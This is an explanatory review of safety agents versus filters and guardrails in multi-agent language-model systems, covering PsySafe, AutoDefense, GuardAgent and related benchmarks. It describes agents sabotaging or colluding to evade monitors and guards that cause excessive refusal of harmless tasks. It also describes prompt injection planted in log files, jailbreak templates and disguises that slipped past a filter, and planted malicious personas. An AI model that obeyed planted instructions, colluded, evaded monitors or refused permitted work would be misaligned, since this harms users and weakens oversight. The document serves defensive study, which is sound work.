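# Dedicated safety agents in multi-agent AI systems, compared with filters and guardrails

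## What safety agents, filters and guardrails do, and how to tell them apart

A multi-agent system is software in which several language-model agents divide a task and pass messages to one another. Each agent is a large language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and the record so far, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and continues. Most are working agents, which do the user's task. Some developers add a safety agent, assigned to prevent, notice or correct harmful behaviour by the other agents. Others leave the agents unchanged and put a filter around the finished system. Running another language model takes time and money, so it matters whether a safety agent makes the working agents behave better or only stops some of their bad outputs.

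Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as multi-agent only when it contains more than one decision-making loop, so a single model that criticises its own draft is still one agent.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Software development is the most familiar case. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a planner turns the user's request into a coding plan, a coder implements it, and a tester writes and runs tests. The tester returns failed code to the coder until it passes or the computing budget runs out. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a planner, a generator and an evaluator for coding sessions lasting several hours. The checking agent has less influence in *AgentMesh* (2025), a similar system, where a reviewer reads the finished code and writes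 a summary. A fuller version might also return the reviewer's comments to the coder.

Suppose a small firm asks a system of this kind to remove log files more than thirty days old from its server. The planner divides the task into finding the logs, checking their dates, deleting the old ones and reporting back. The coder writes a script and runs it. The reviewer is the safety agent, with instructions to look for harm. The coder might write a deletion command so broad that it also removes the customer records in the same folder. Or someone might have planted a sentence in a log file telling any agent that reads it to send the server's passwords to an outside address. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, in order to redirect it, is called prompt injection. A jailbreak instead comes from the user, who writes a prompt to make a model ignore its safety training.

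Mistakes can spread in a multi-agent system because each agent builds on the previous agent's output. Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations and found that systems whose agents worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while systems that routed work through a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These were errors in ordinary tasks such as financial analysis and web browsing. On step-by-step planning, every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. The figures support having a checkpoint somewhere, but they don't show whether it needs a safety role.

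### Where a safeguard acts, and what it can do

A guardrail is any check placed around a model or agent that can block or change what goes in or comes out. *guardscope* (2026) applies the term to toolkits for programming sequences of checks, models trained to classify text, and agents that reason about another agent's actions. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trace how guardrails developed from hand-written rules to classifiers to reasoning guards, and note that rules are transparent and take little compute but generalise poorly. A post-hoc filter is a type of guardrail added to a finished system. It passes or blocks text or actions and does not otherwise change how the system works.

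In the log-file example, a check could examine any of four things: the firm's request (the input), the plan the planner sends to the coder (a message between agents), the deletion command before it runs (a proposed action), or the report sent back to the firm (the final output). NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* adds the documents a system retrieves and the course of a conversation. *MAS-Guard* (2026) also intercepts the results that tools return, where the planted sentence would arrive.

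Input and output checks are the most common kind, according to NVIDIA, but in this example they would miss nearly everything. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, says that its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. The firm's request and the final report that the old logs are gone are both harmless, so neither check would catch the loss of the customer records in between. For cases like this, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that makes the change.

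Most guardrails can block, and some can also advise the agent. *MENTOR* (2026), a shield for agents that use tools, returns a verdict and a suggestion as text alongside the tool's result. A check may also send work back for revision. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built guardrails that answer each proposed tool call with a pass, a block or corrective feedback. After feedback, the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a limit, beyond which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The most far-reaching power is to rewrite another agent's instructions. For example, the reviewer might change the coder's standing instructions so that every script must list the files it will delete before it deletes them.

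A component's powers matter more than its label. In OpenAI's sample code, the guardrail is an agent with a name and instructions. It reads a customer's message, gives its reasoning on whether the customer wants help with maths homework, and returns yes or no; a yes stops the run. An agent that can only pass or block is a filter, however well it reasons. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) similarly observes that a family of guard models and guard agents "share a binary output type" even though they work very differently. Conversely, the guardrails of Naik and colleagues are lightweight and rule-based, with no safety agent among them, but they can send work back. They recovered 19.9% of failures while wrongly flagging 0.5% of correct behaviour, although many of those failures were skipped or mistaken tool calls rather than harmful acts.

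A layered design uses several separate safeguards, so that harm must get past more than one of them. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. An integrated design builds safety into the working agents through their instructions, roles or training. A reviewer agent that can rewrite a coding agent's instructions falls somewhere in between, because it is separate but works by changing the other agent.

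### Four tests of better behaviour

Core behaviour is what the working agents plan, say and do before any safeguard blocks it. A filter can reduce harmful outputs to nearly zero without changing core behaviour. For example, a coding agent may keep writing the same dangerous scripts while the filter stops them. A claim that a safety agent improves behaviour should therefore meet four tests.

There should be fewer harmful intermediate steps as well as fewer harmful outputs. In the example, this means counting both how often the coder drafts a command that would delete the customer records and how often the records are deleted. A reviewer that blocks every such draft prevents the deletions but doesn't reduce the number of drafts. That number falls if the reviewer's comments on one script lead the coder to write the next one properly.

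The system should also offer a safe and useful alternative instead of just refusing. Blocking the script protects the records but leaves the firm with a full disk, whereas a reviewer that returns the script with a note to touch only old log files lets the firm free up space safely. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested a guard that reads an agent's plan before each action and returns "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An update includes written feedback, and the agent plans again, up to three times. The main test paired 51 harmless tasks with 40 instructions from attackers and ran them on agents built from four models. On average, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to cause harm that succeed, fell from 74.45% to 10.42%. The share of users' tasks that the agents completed despite the attack rose from 28.45% to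 68.60%.

Sun and colleagues also put an older guard model, trained to rate the safety of tool use, into the same framework. With one of the four models, when the attack was hidden in a tool's results, the older guard did slightly better than the new one on attack success alone, letting through 4.24% of attacks against 6.05%. But with the older guard, the agent refused 94.63% of the time and finished 0.59% of the users' tasks, against 61.59% with the new guard.

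A safeguard should also preserve benign performance, meaning how well the system does harmless tasks. The completion figures above come from tasks under attack, so they don't measure this, and the firm would want to test its reviewer on ordinary, harmless requests. A second benchmark used by Sun and colleagues comes closer, because it scores agents jointly for helping with harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. The average score rose from 62.42 to 80.92. The score for GPT-5.1, the agent that had balanced the two best at the start, fell from 80.31 to 79.73 even though it carried out less harmful work, which suggests that it did worse on some harmless tasks.

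The last and strictest of the four tests is whether the gain lasts after the safety agent is removed. A developer could switch the reviewer off after a month and see what the coder writes. The design of Sun and colleagues gives little reason to expect a lasting gain, because the feedback goes into the agent's temporary context and doesn't change the underlying model. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes two more durable methods. In the first, a separate agent analyses a failure and stores a written lesson, which the working agent retrieves when a similar task comes up. The lesson would remain available without the reviewer for as long as the memory is kept. In the second, developers train the model on its own successful attempts, which changes its weights and is an alternative to adding a separate agent. A safeguard that fails this test may still be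 well worth running, but the improvement then depends on keeping it switched on.

### Error rates when harm is rare

A safeguard's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses the terms "false-alarm rate" and "missed-danger rate" for similar quantities.

Suppose the reviewer checks 10,000 proposed actions, of which 10 are harmful, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It blocks 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one in twelve of its blocks is correct, and somebody has to pick out the harmless actions or that work doesn't get done. On a test set with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless actions, the same reviewer would block 4,550 actions, and about 99% of those blocks would be correct.

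In *StepShield* (2026), a language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of harmful runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%. Since 8.1% of the runs in the test set were harmful, about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. A pattern-matching guard caught 86% of harmful runs, but its false positive rate was 78%, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic rate of harm, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that benchmarks contain far more harm than any real deployment. If only one run in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

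Operators cannot calculate these rates from their logs alone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the share of traffic a guardrail blocks does not estimate its false positive rate, because somebody must first establish which blocked items were harmless. Attack success rates also depend on which attacks are tested. Sun and colleagues used two ready-made templates for inserting the attackers' instructions. A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is closer to a best case, because in adaptive testing the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence.

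### Can filtering afterwards work?

Cao and colleagues call post-hoc filtering "inherently fragile". In the arrangement they criticise, the agent generates an action freely and a separate module then compares it with rules, a list of forbidden words or a classifier. Whoever builds that module has to foresee every possible violation, and the difficulty grows combinatorially with the range of things the agent can do. Their alternative removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Let C be the set of actions that satisfy every safety rule, and let π_raw(a|s) be the probability that the unrestricted agent picks action a in situation s. The restricted agent then follows

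π_safe(a|s) = π_raw(a|s) / (total π_raw of all actions in C), if a is in C, and 0 otherwise.

If the coder would delete the whole folder with probability 0.5, delete only the old logs with probability 0.3 and list the files with probability 0.2, then ruling out the whole-folder deletion raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, the software does this while the model generates text, by giving zero probability to any word fragment that would lead to an unsafe action.

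The coder then takes a permitted action instead of running into a refusal, which is an advantage. But the original difficulty mostly shifts to writing the rules that define C. A violation that nobody foresaw remains inside C unless the rules list what is allowed and exclude everything else, and a filter could use such a list too. The coder itself doesn't improve, so the 0.5 returns if the restriction is lifted.

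Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that there can be models for which no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a related result for outputs that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, and they also show limits on filters that may edit prompts. They concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, so the proofs rule out a guarantee for every model but leave open how well filters work on the models people use. The limit on prompt filters also applies to an agent that only screens prompts, unless the agent is about as powerful as the model it checks. Ball and colleagues then ask how anyone is to align such an agent.

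*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that safety should come from the agent's own reasoning about risk rather than depend solely on static outside rules. Yang and colleagues add that guardrails that work on benchmarks often fail when agents visit unfamiliar websites.

Defenders of separate checks can accept most of this. An outside verifier doesn't require retraining the agent and, according to *AgentTrust* (2026), catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. Operators can change its rules without changing the model. They can also audit it. *Persona Guardrail*, for example, records each decision with the version of the policy behind it. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) describes a layer for agents on personal computers that allows an action, denies it or asks the user, and reports that it made the expected decision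 in 13 of 14 test cases. In the remaining case, it should have asked the user to approve a deletion inside a temporary test folder. Instead, a rule against wiping the entire disk blocked the deletion, because the folder's path begins with the same character as the disk's. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake illustrates both positions, since nobody had foreseen how broadly the rule would apply, yet Aravind could trace the error to a single line.

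A separate check can also be shielded from hostile text. OpenAI advises giving a reviewer of sensitive actions the exact proposed action and "only the context needed to evaluate it". A reviewer that never opens the log files cannot be misled by the sentence planted in one of them. But a reviewer that sees only a deletion command and a folder name cannot tell that the folder contains the customer records. The guard of Sun and colleagues instead reads the agent's whole history, including tool results, and uses it to write feedback that helps the agent still complete the user's task.

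## PsySafe: a police agent and a doctor agent tested against input filters

Few experiments have tested safety agents and filters against the same attack. *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early one, and it tested a "police" agent, a "doctor" agent and two input filters. Zhang and colleagues released the paper in January 2024 and published it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their working agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model several generations behind those in use now.

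The attack was text that described a cruel and dishonest personality and told the agent to adopt it. It appeared in both the user's message and each working agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. The defence tests used AutoGen, a framework for conversations among agents, with a planner and an assistant speaking in turn for three rounds. Of the 125 tasks, 60 were harmless requests, half of them for code, and 65 were dangerous, five from each of 13 categories such as malware and fraud.

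### Process danger and joint danger

GPT-3.5 Turbo also served as the judge, labelling each message dangerous or safe. From these labels Zhang and colleagues calculated two rates. The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which at least one agent does something dangerous. The joint danger rate is the share of tasks in which all the agents do so in the same round. If d_i(p, r) is 1 when agent i's message on task p in round r is dangerous, and 0 otherwise, then for N agents

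joint danger rate in round r = (number of tasks p where d_1(p, r) = … = d_N(p, r) = 1) / (total number of tasks).

PsySafe's formula for the process rate also refers to a single round, but the paper reports one figure per condition and describes it as covering the whole interaction.

One conversation published in PsySafe counts as process danger but not as joint danger. The user wants a platform where historians can share animations. The planner, under attack, proposes a system with fake privacy protections, and the assistant refuses to help.

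Both measures are coarse. Under the process rate, one dangerous message in the first round is enough for a conversation to count as dangerous, even if the agents behave perfectly afterwards. The joint rate counts only cases where both agents misbehave, so it falls when one behaves and the other carries on. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a later defence, was tested by measuring the share of agents that misbehave, which would show partial improvement.

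### How the police, the doctor and the filters work

The police agent takes part in the conversation. Its entire instruction is one sentence telling it to check the safety of responses from the two working agents, the planner and the assistant, and correct them. It criticises anything dangerous they write, and its criticism is added to the record that both agents read before they write again. Zhang and colleagues describe no power to delete a message or stop the run, so the police agent can only influence what the others do next.

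The doctor agent acts before the task starts. Each working agent answers a questionnaire adapted from the "Dirty Dozen", a short test of manipulative, callous and narcissistic traits in people. It has 12 statements, such as "I use deceit or lies to get my way". The agent scores 1 point for answering that a statement doesn't describe it, 5 for "somewhat" and 9 for "definitely", so totals run from 12 to 108. If the total is too high, the doctor receives the agent's answers and system prompt. It rewrites the prompt to turn negative traits into positive ones and add more positive traits, while keeping the job description. The agent then retakes the questionnaire under the new prompt, and the cycle repeats until its score falls below a threshold, which was 20 in the experiments. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues call the doctor an "offline" defence and the police an "online" one.

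The filters were GPT-4, prompted to look for dangerous content, and Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each checked the user's message and blocked it if it seemed dangerous. Neither received the system prompts, which contained the other copy of the attack, or the agents' messages to each other.

### Results on harmless and dangerous tasks

The figures below are percentages of tasks, all with the attack present. Lower is safer.

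| Defence | Harmless tasks: joint, round 1 | Harmless tasks: joint, round 3 | Harmless tasks: process | Dangerous tasks: joint, round 1 | Dangerous tasks: joint, round 3 | Dangerous tasks: process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 45.0 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 21.5 | 98.4 |
| Llama Guard | 50.0 | 45.0 | 98.3 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4 filter | 41.6 | 38.3 | 83.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4 filter, disguised prompt | 36.6 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 29.2 | 26.2 | 89.2 |
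| Police agent | 41.6 | 15.0 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 4.6 | 98.4 |
| Doctor agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 26.2 |

Both safety agents did much better than the filters on harmless tasks. By the third round, the joint danger rate was 45% both with no defence and with Llama Guard, compared with 15% with the police agent and zero with the doctor agent. The requests were harmless, so the filters had only the planted personality to detect, and Llama Guard flagged one message in 60.

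The police agent's effect grew over the conversation. On dangerous tasks, the joint rate in the first round was 38.4% both with and without the police agent, but by the third round it was 4.6% with the agent and 21.5% without. This pattern would be expected if criticism changes what the working agents write next, and a filter on the user's message would not produce it. Undefended agents also became somewhat safer over the rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to dangerous text accumulating in the conversation until it triggers the model's own safety training, and the police agent seems to speed this up.

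Even so, with the police agent present, at least one working agent wrote something dangerous in each of the 60 harmless tasks. Much of this may have happened before any criticism arrived, so the 100% process rate doesn't show that the criticism failed. But an operator who needed to prevent the first dangerous message could not rely on the criticism. The joint rate also doesn't show whether one or both agents had stopped behaving dangerously by the third round.

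With the doctor, the process rate on harmless tasks fell to 21.6% (13 of 60 tasks). When Zhang and colleagues ran the same two agents without an attack on a larger set of tasks, the process rate was 2.0% on harmless tasks and 31.2% on dangerous ones. The doctor therefore brought attacked agents back to roughly their normal rate on dangerous tasks but left them well above it on harmless ones.

Filtering did best on dangerous tasks. The GPT-4 filter flagged 95% of the messages, keeping them from reaching the agents. This cut the process rate to 4.6%, or three tasks in 65, compared with 26.2% with the doctor and 98.4% with the police agent. But when the researchers added a simple disguise to the prompt, the filter flagged only 6.2% of the messages and the process rate rose to 89.2%.

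The filter also made no visible difference to the conversations it let through. On harmless tasks, the GPT-4 filter blocked 10 of 60. The other 50 conversations all contained something dangerous, and in 23 of them (46%) both agents misbehaved in the third round, almost exactly the same rate as without a defense.

### Did the doctor reform the agents or delete the attack?

The attack added a list of negative traits to the system prompt, and the doctor agent was instructed to replace negative traits there with positive ones. The doctor may therefore have simply removed the attack. A developer could do the same without a language model by restoring a saved clean copy of each prompt.

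Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack through the user's message alone, leaving the system prompts clean. This is roughly the situation the doctor would create if it only deleted text from those prompts. On the same 60 harmless tasks, the process rate was still 100% and the third-round joint rate was 15%. With the doctor, which faced both parts of the attack, the rates were 21.6% and zero. Deletion alone therefore doesn't explain the doctor's result, provided the user's message still carried the attack after the doctor had finished. The most likely explanation is that the positive traits the doctor wrote into the prompts helped the agents resist the remaining hostile text. The comparison is less reliable on dangerous tasks, because the published percentages for the message-only attack don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 65.

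So the working agents did behave better, in that they wrote fewer dangerous things before any safeguard blocked them. But the experiment doesn't show whether the doctor agent was needed, because it lacks a control in which every agent gets the same paragraph about honesty and kindness in its system prompt, with no questionnaire and no safety agent. If that had worked equally well, the improvement would be due to a better system prompt, which is an integrated design and costs almost nothing to run.

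Some later designs explicitly treat the problem as contaminated text. In *PropGuard* (2026), a remediation agent receives the state of the agent where the harm entered, including its memory and tool outputs. It cleans the contaminated part and writes a new reply to the original task. The system then replays the later steps using that reply. This assumes that the working agent was sound until hostile content entered its context. The same assumption fits PsySafe better than the language of therapy does, since the doctor agent edits a prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

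### The questionnaire as a detector

The threshold of 20 is hard to reconcile with the published scores. An agent can stay below 20 only if it rejects at least 11 of the 12 statements and answers "somewhat" to no more than one. Yet the AutoGen agents averaged 31 to 33 before any attack, and 41 to 44 after treatment. If they scored like that at the screening stage, the doctor would also have treated agents that nobody had attacked, and no agent would have scored low enough for treatment to end. Perhaps the researchers recorded the published scores later, after the treated agents had also read the hostile user message. The paper doesn't explain the gap or give a false positive rate for the questionnaire.

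Across the four agent frameworks they tested, Zhang and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.41 between an agent's score and whether its behaviour was dangerous, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. Part of the correlation may arise because the attack raises both the score and the danger, in which case the score would be less useful for predicting which of several attacked agents will misbehave.

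In PsySafe's other results, questionnaire scores clearly failed to match behavior in both directions. Under the full attack, agents built on GPT-4 Turbo averaged 99 on the questionnaire, compared with 85 for GPT-3.5 agents, but they were never jointly dangerous in any round on harmless tasks. When the attack came only through the user's message on dangerous tasks, the GPT-3.5 agents averaged 32, compared with 31 without an attack. A doctor agent would have seen almost no sign of a problem in those scores, even though the process rate rose from 31.2% to 76.9%.

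Research on other models gives further reason for doubt. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared language models' self-reported personality traits with their choices in behavioural tasks. The self-reports were stable but did not consistently predict behaviour. Agreement was close to chance for small and medium-sized models and sporadic for the largest.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons why a model's questionnaire answers might match its behaviour. Something stable may shape both, or the answers may still be in the context when the model acts and prime it to be consistent. In PsySafe, the planted personality could be that stable influence, because it was in the system prompt both when the agent filled in the questionnaire and when it worked. A questionnaire may therefore be a reasonable way to find hostile text that is already in a prompt, but it would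 not detect a prompt injection that the agent later meets on a web page.

It is also risky to use the same questionnaire to diagnose an agent and to decide when its treatment is finished. The doctor sees the agent's answers and keeps rewriting until the score is low enough, so it could settle on wording that improves the answers more than the agent's behavior.

### What the comparison with filters leaves out

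Both filters checked inputs. An output filter that read each message before the other agent or the user received it would have been a fairer comparison for the police agent. A developer could have built one from the researchers' judge, which labelled every message dangerous or safe, by blocking the messages it labelled dangerous. This filter would have scored zero in every column of the table, because the same judge would have measured the results. Its real error rate would depend on how well the judge agreed with people. The researchers had one person label the undefended conversations. This person found joint danger in the third round in 48.3% of harmless tasks, and the judge found it in 45.0%. But the researchers published only the totals, which can match even when the person and the judge disagree about individual messages.

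*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing comparison and used newer models. In its coding tests, GPT-5 Nano monitored a compromised agent running the much stronger GPT-5.4. The tests compared a monitor that judged each action on its own with a guardian agent that also remembered what had come before. Both cut the compromised agent's attack success rate by 60 percentage points, but neither gave measurable protection when agents colluded. The guardian agent therefore had no clear advantage over the simpler monitor on these tests. The attacks were fixed templates, so the 60-point reduction may overstate how well both work.

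PsySafe tested an adaptive attack only against the GPT-4 filter, whose protection fell sharply when the researchers changed the prompt to get past it. They did not test an attack designed around the questionnaire or the police agent's criticism. The paper therefore compares the filter's worst result with results for the two agents that may be close to their best.

For harmless tasks, the sample is large enough to distinguish the police agent from no defense. The police agent's 15% is 9 tasks out of 60, and the undefended 45% is 27. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 8 to 26% and 33 to 58%, don't overlap. The doctor agent's zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. On the full set of 200 harmless tasks, the undefended third-round rate was 41.3%, so the smaller sample looks representative.

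On the dangerous tasks, the undefended joint danger rate in the third round was 21.5% in the sample of 65 but only 7.5% on the full set of 659, with the same model, framework and attack. Equal sampling from the 13 categories may explain some of this difference. The police agent reduced the sample's rate from 21.5% to 4.6%, which probably overstates what it would achieve on the full set, where there was much less joint danger to remove.

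PsySafe did not measure benign performance. Its "safe tasks" are harmless requests made under attack, and the judge assessed only whether each reply was dangerous, not whether it was useful. An agent that refused every request would have scored zero, the best possible result. The doctor's rewriting could plausibly reduce benign performance, because the doctor has to preserve the job description while changing the text around it, but PsySafe did not test whether the treated planner still planned as well as before.

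PsySafe didn't directly test whether a safety agent's effect lasts after the agent is gone, but the doctor agent's results hint that it can. The doctor finishes before the conversation starts, so the low danger rates over three rounds come from agents working without it. The improvement would probably last as long as the rewritten prompt did, and disappear if an operator restored the old prompt or an attacker replaced the new one. The police agent was present throughout. Removing it after the second round would have been an easy way to test whether its criticism had a lasting effect, at least within that conversation.

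### Related tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either agent on a 2025 or 2026 model, and the room for improvement depends on the model. GPT-4 Turbo agents under the same attack had a third-round joint rate of zero with no defence, so a police agent could not have lowered it. Their process rate on harmless tasks was still 83.3%, but the police agent made no difference on that measure with GPT-3.5.

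*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested the nearest successor to the doctor, an "enforcement agent", on teams of five GPT-4o agents playing clinicians, one of which had been given a malicious personality. The enforcement agent scores each member on a ten-item personality scale and flags those above 60. It acts only if a flagged agent's messages then contain concrete signs of danger, such as fabricated data. It isolates that agent, for example by dropping its messages to the team's leader, rather than rewriting any agent's prompt.

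On a 90-point scale of medical ethics, safety rose from 72.2 to 74.8 in teams with a leader and from 69.1 to 76.0 in teams with a shared pool of messages. The gain was under 1.5 points in two other arrangements. The malicious agent had lowered the scores by less than 10% in every arrangement, so there was little to recover.

The police agent checks and corrects messages. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an Inspector agent with a similar job against a planted malicious personality. In a chain of three small Qwen2.5 agents, the Inspector cut attack success from 21.8% to 2.0%.

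PsySafe's attack may be unusually easy to catch, because an openly cruel agent gives a questionnaire or a critic much more evidence than a saboteur who stays polite. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a detector that infers personality from what agents write, and tested it on GPT-4o-mini agents. In teams with a central coordinator, it found agents with PsySafe's planted traits with an F1 score above 89 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of culprits found.) For four kinds of quiet sabotage, such as steering the team towards a second-best answer, F1 was between 67 and 78. They also point out that PsySafe's doctor needs complete access to every agent's prompt, which an outside user of a commercial system wouldn't have.

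Xie and colleagues also compared correcting a suspect agent with removing it. To correct an agent, the system plays the client and persuades the agent over several turns to return to its assigned role. The hostile instruction stays in the agent's prompt, so any improvement has to come from the conversation, as it does with the police agent. Against the second-best-answer attack, removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, recovering about 10 percentage points of accuracy in several settings. On coding tasks, removal made the team worse, probably because it lost a member, while correction raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

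## AutoDefense and GuardAgent: agents that check another system from outside

The filters in PsySafe were single models, but a developer can also build a filter out of agents. This takes more compute than running a single classifier. Experiments since 2024 give a fair idea of what the extra agents add, and in several of them the agents' instructions mattered more than the number of agents.

### How AutoDefense judges an answer

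*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) filters a chatbot's answers. An input agent puts the answer into a template with OpenAI's content policy, and a group of agents analyses it. An output agent then sends the user either the original answer or a fixed refusal. It could rewrite the answer using the group's comments instead of refusing, but the experiments used only the fixed refusal.

In the largest version of AutoDefense, a coordinator calls on three agents in turn. An intention analyser infers the answer's purpose, a prompt analyser guesses which plain question could have produced the answer, and a judge reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid. None of them sees the user's message, because a jailbreak in it might mislead them too. Guessing the question restores some of the missing context. A paragraph about joining two wires under a dashboard looks more suspicious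 beside the question "How do I steal a car?", and Zeng and colleagues expected such a question to trigger the model's own safety training.

AutoDefense's main test is now dated. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the attack was a single fixed jailbreak template wrapped around 390 harmful questions, with five answers collected for each. Without a defence, 55.74% of the 1,950 attempts succeeded. Three agents running on Llama 2 13B, a small open model, cut this to 7.95%. Llama Guard cut it to 21.28% when it read both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI's moderation service, which read only the answer, cut it only to 53.79%.

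The three agents also had a false positive rate of 6.76% on 1,000 ordinary exchanges, replacing about one harmless answer in fifteen with a refusal. Zeng and colleagues describe Llama Guard's false positive rate as low, so AutoDefense may lead partly because it is stricter.

### One, two or three agents

A single agent prompted to work through the same steps reduced attack success to 9.44%. That accounts for 46.3 of the 47.8 percentage points of improvement, and dividing the work among three agents added the other 1.5. An older method, Self Defense, also uses one model to judge the answer, but without those steps, and it only reduced attack success to 43.64%.

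Zeng and colleagues then ran the agents on nine different models. Going from one agent to three reduced both attack success and false positives on only two, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B. On five others, three agents blocked fewer harmless answers but let more attacks succeed. With GPT-3.5, for example, the false positive rate fell from 4.44% to 0.96% while attack success rose from 7.44% to 13.95%. On the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, three agents let fewer attacks succeed but blocked more harmless answers. On the 7B version, attack success fell from 10.87% to 3.13%, but the false positive rate rose from 17.16% to 37.32%. So for most models, the extra agents made the filter stricter or more lenient without making it clearly better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones.

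On the 7B model, adding Llama Guard, which was trained specifically as a filter, to the three agents helped more. The false positive rate dropped to 6.80%, less than half the single agent's rate, while attack success was 11.08%, about the same as the single agent's.

The check also takes longer with more agents. On one high-end graphics processor, it took 2.81 seconds with one agent, 5.53 with two and 6.95 with three.

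### What held up in later tests

Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, reran AutoDefense against the original jailbreak template (A) and two others (B and C). They wanted to try newer models, but they used GPT-3.5 for both the chatbot and the agents, and GPT-4.1 only to grade the answers. Each template produced 390 answers. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 48.7% of the time with template A, 29.7% with B and 55.1% with C.

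Wit and Pang call a harmful answer that gets through a "false positive". The term has the opposite meaning in this report, so the table describes the errors in words.

| Template | Agents | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 of 190 (2.6%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |
| A | 2 | 36 of 190 (18.9%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| A | 3 | 41 of 190 (21.6%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%) |
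| B | 1 | 5 of 116 (4.3%) | 200 of 274 (73.0%) |
| B | 2 | 29 of 116 (25.0%) | 26 of 274 (9.5%) |
| B | 3 | 31 of 116 (26.7%) | 3 of 274 (1.1%) |
| C | 1 | 6 of 215 (2.8%) | 110 of 175 (62.9%) |
| C | 2 | 82 of 215 (38.1%) | 40 of 175 (22.9%) |
| C | 3 | 139 of 215 (64.7%) | 19 of 175 (10.9%) |

Every version was safer than no defence. Counting all 390 attempts, three agents cut attack success to 10.5% on template A and 7.9% on template B, but only to 35.6% on template C. All three templates showed the same trade-off that Zeng and colleagues had found with GPT-3.5. With each added agent, the defence blocked fewer harmless answers but let more harmful ones through. The number of agents that made the fewest mistakes overall depended on the template, and an operator doesn't know in advance which attack will come.

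It is hard to predict false alarms in ordinary use from the table, because all its answers came from jailbreak prompts. The harmless answers are those where the jailbreak failed. Many were probably refusals, and a user loses nothing when a filter replaces one refusal with another.

Wit and Pang suspect that splitting up the analysis keeps the agents from assessing the answer as a whole. Some of the errors were disagreements about what counts as harm. For instance, GPT-4.1 marked as harmful a list of programming languages common in malware, while the agents called it factual. In a few other cases, Wit and Pang thought the grader was wrong. They put the added delay at about two seconds per interaction, which they consider a real obstacle for a commercial service.

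Hu and Hooi (2026) tested AutoDefense on a recent chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, as a baseline for their own system in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They applied four families of jailbreak to a standard set of harmful requests. AutoDefense cut the average attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.2%, although for one family it only fell from 10.3% to 8.5%. So AutoDefense still works on a newer model, but there is less harm left for it to remove. It also lowered the chatbot's accuracy from 95.1% to 92.1% on a general knowledge exam and from 97.3% to 94.4% on school mathematics, presumably because the filter replaced some correct answers.

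### How GuardAgent turns a written rule into a program

AutoDefense judges the content of a text, but many rules for working agents are about who may do what, and the wording of an answer reveals little about that. For example, the same list of lab results is harmless when a doctor asks for it but a breach of privacy when someone in the billing office does.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety agent for rules of this kind. The operator gives it the rules in plain language and a description of the agent it will guard. For each task, GuardAgent also reads the user's request and the guarded agent's log.

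Suppose an administrator asks a hospital's agent for a patient's lab results. GuardAgent's language model first writes a plan to identify the user's role, look up which databases that role can access, check the log for the databases the agent used, and compare the two lists. The model then turns the plan into a short Python program that calls ready-made functions, such as one that compares permitted with required databases. The model can consult worked examples from similar cases at both stages. The lab database is not on the administrator's list, so the program prints "access denied" and names the database. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the code.

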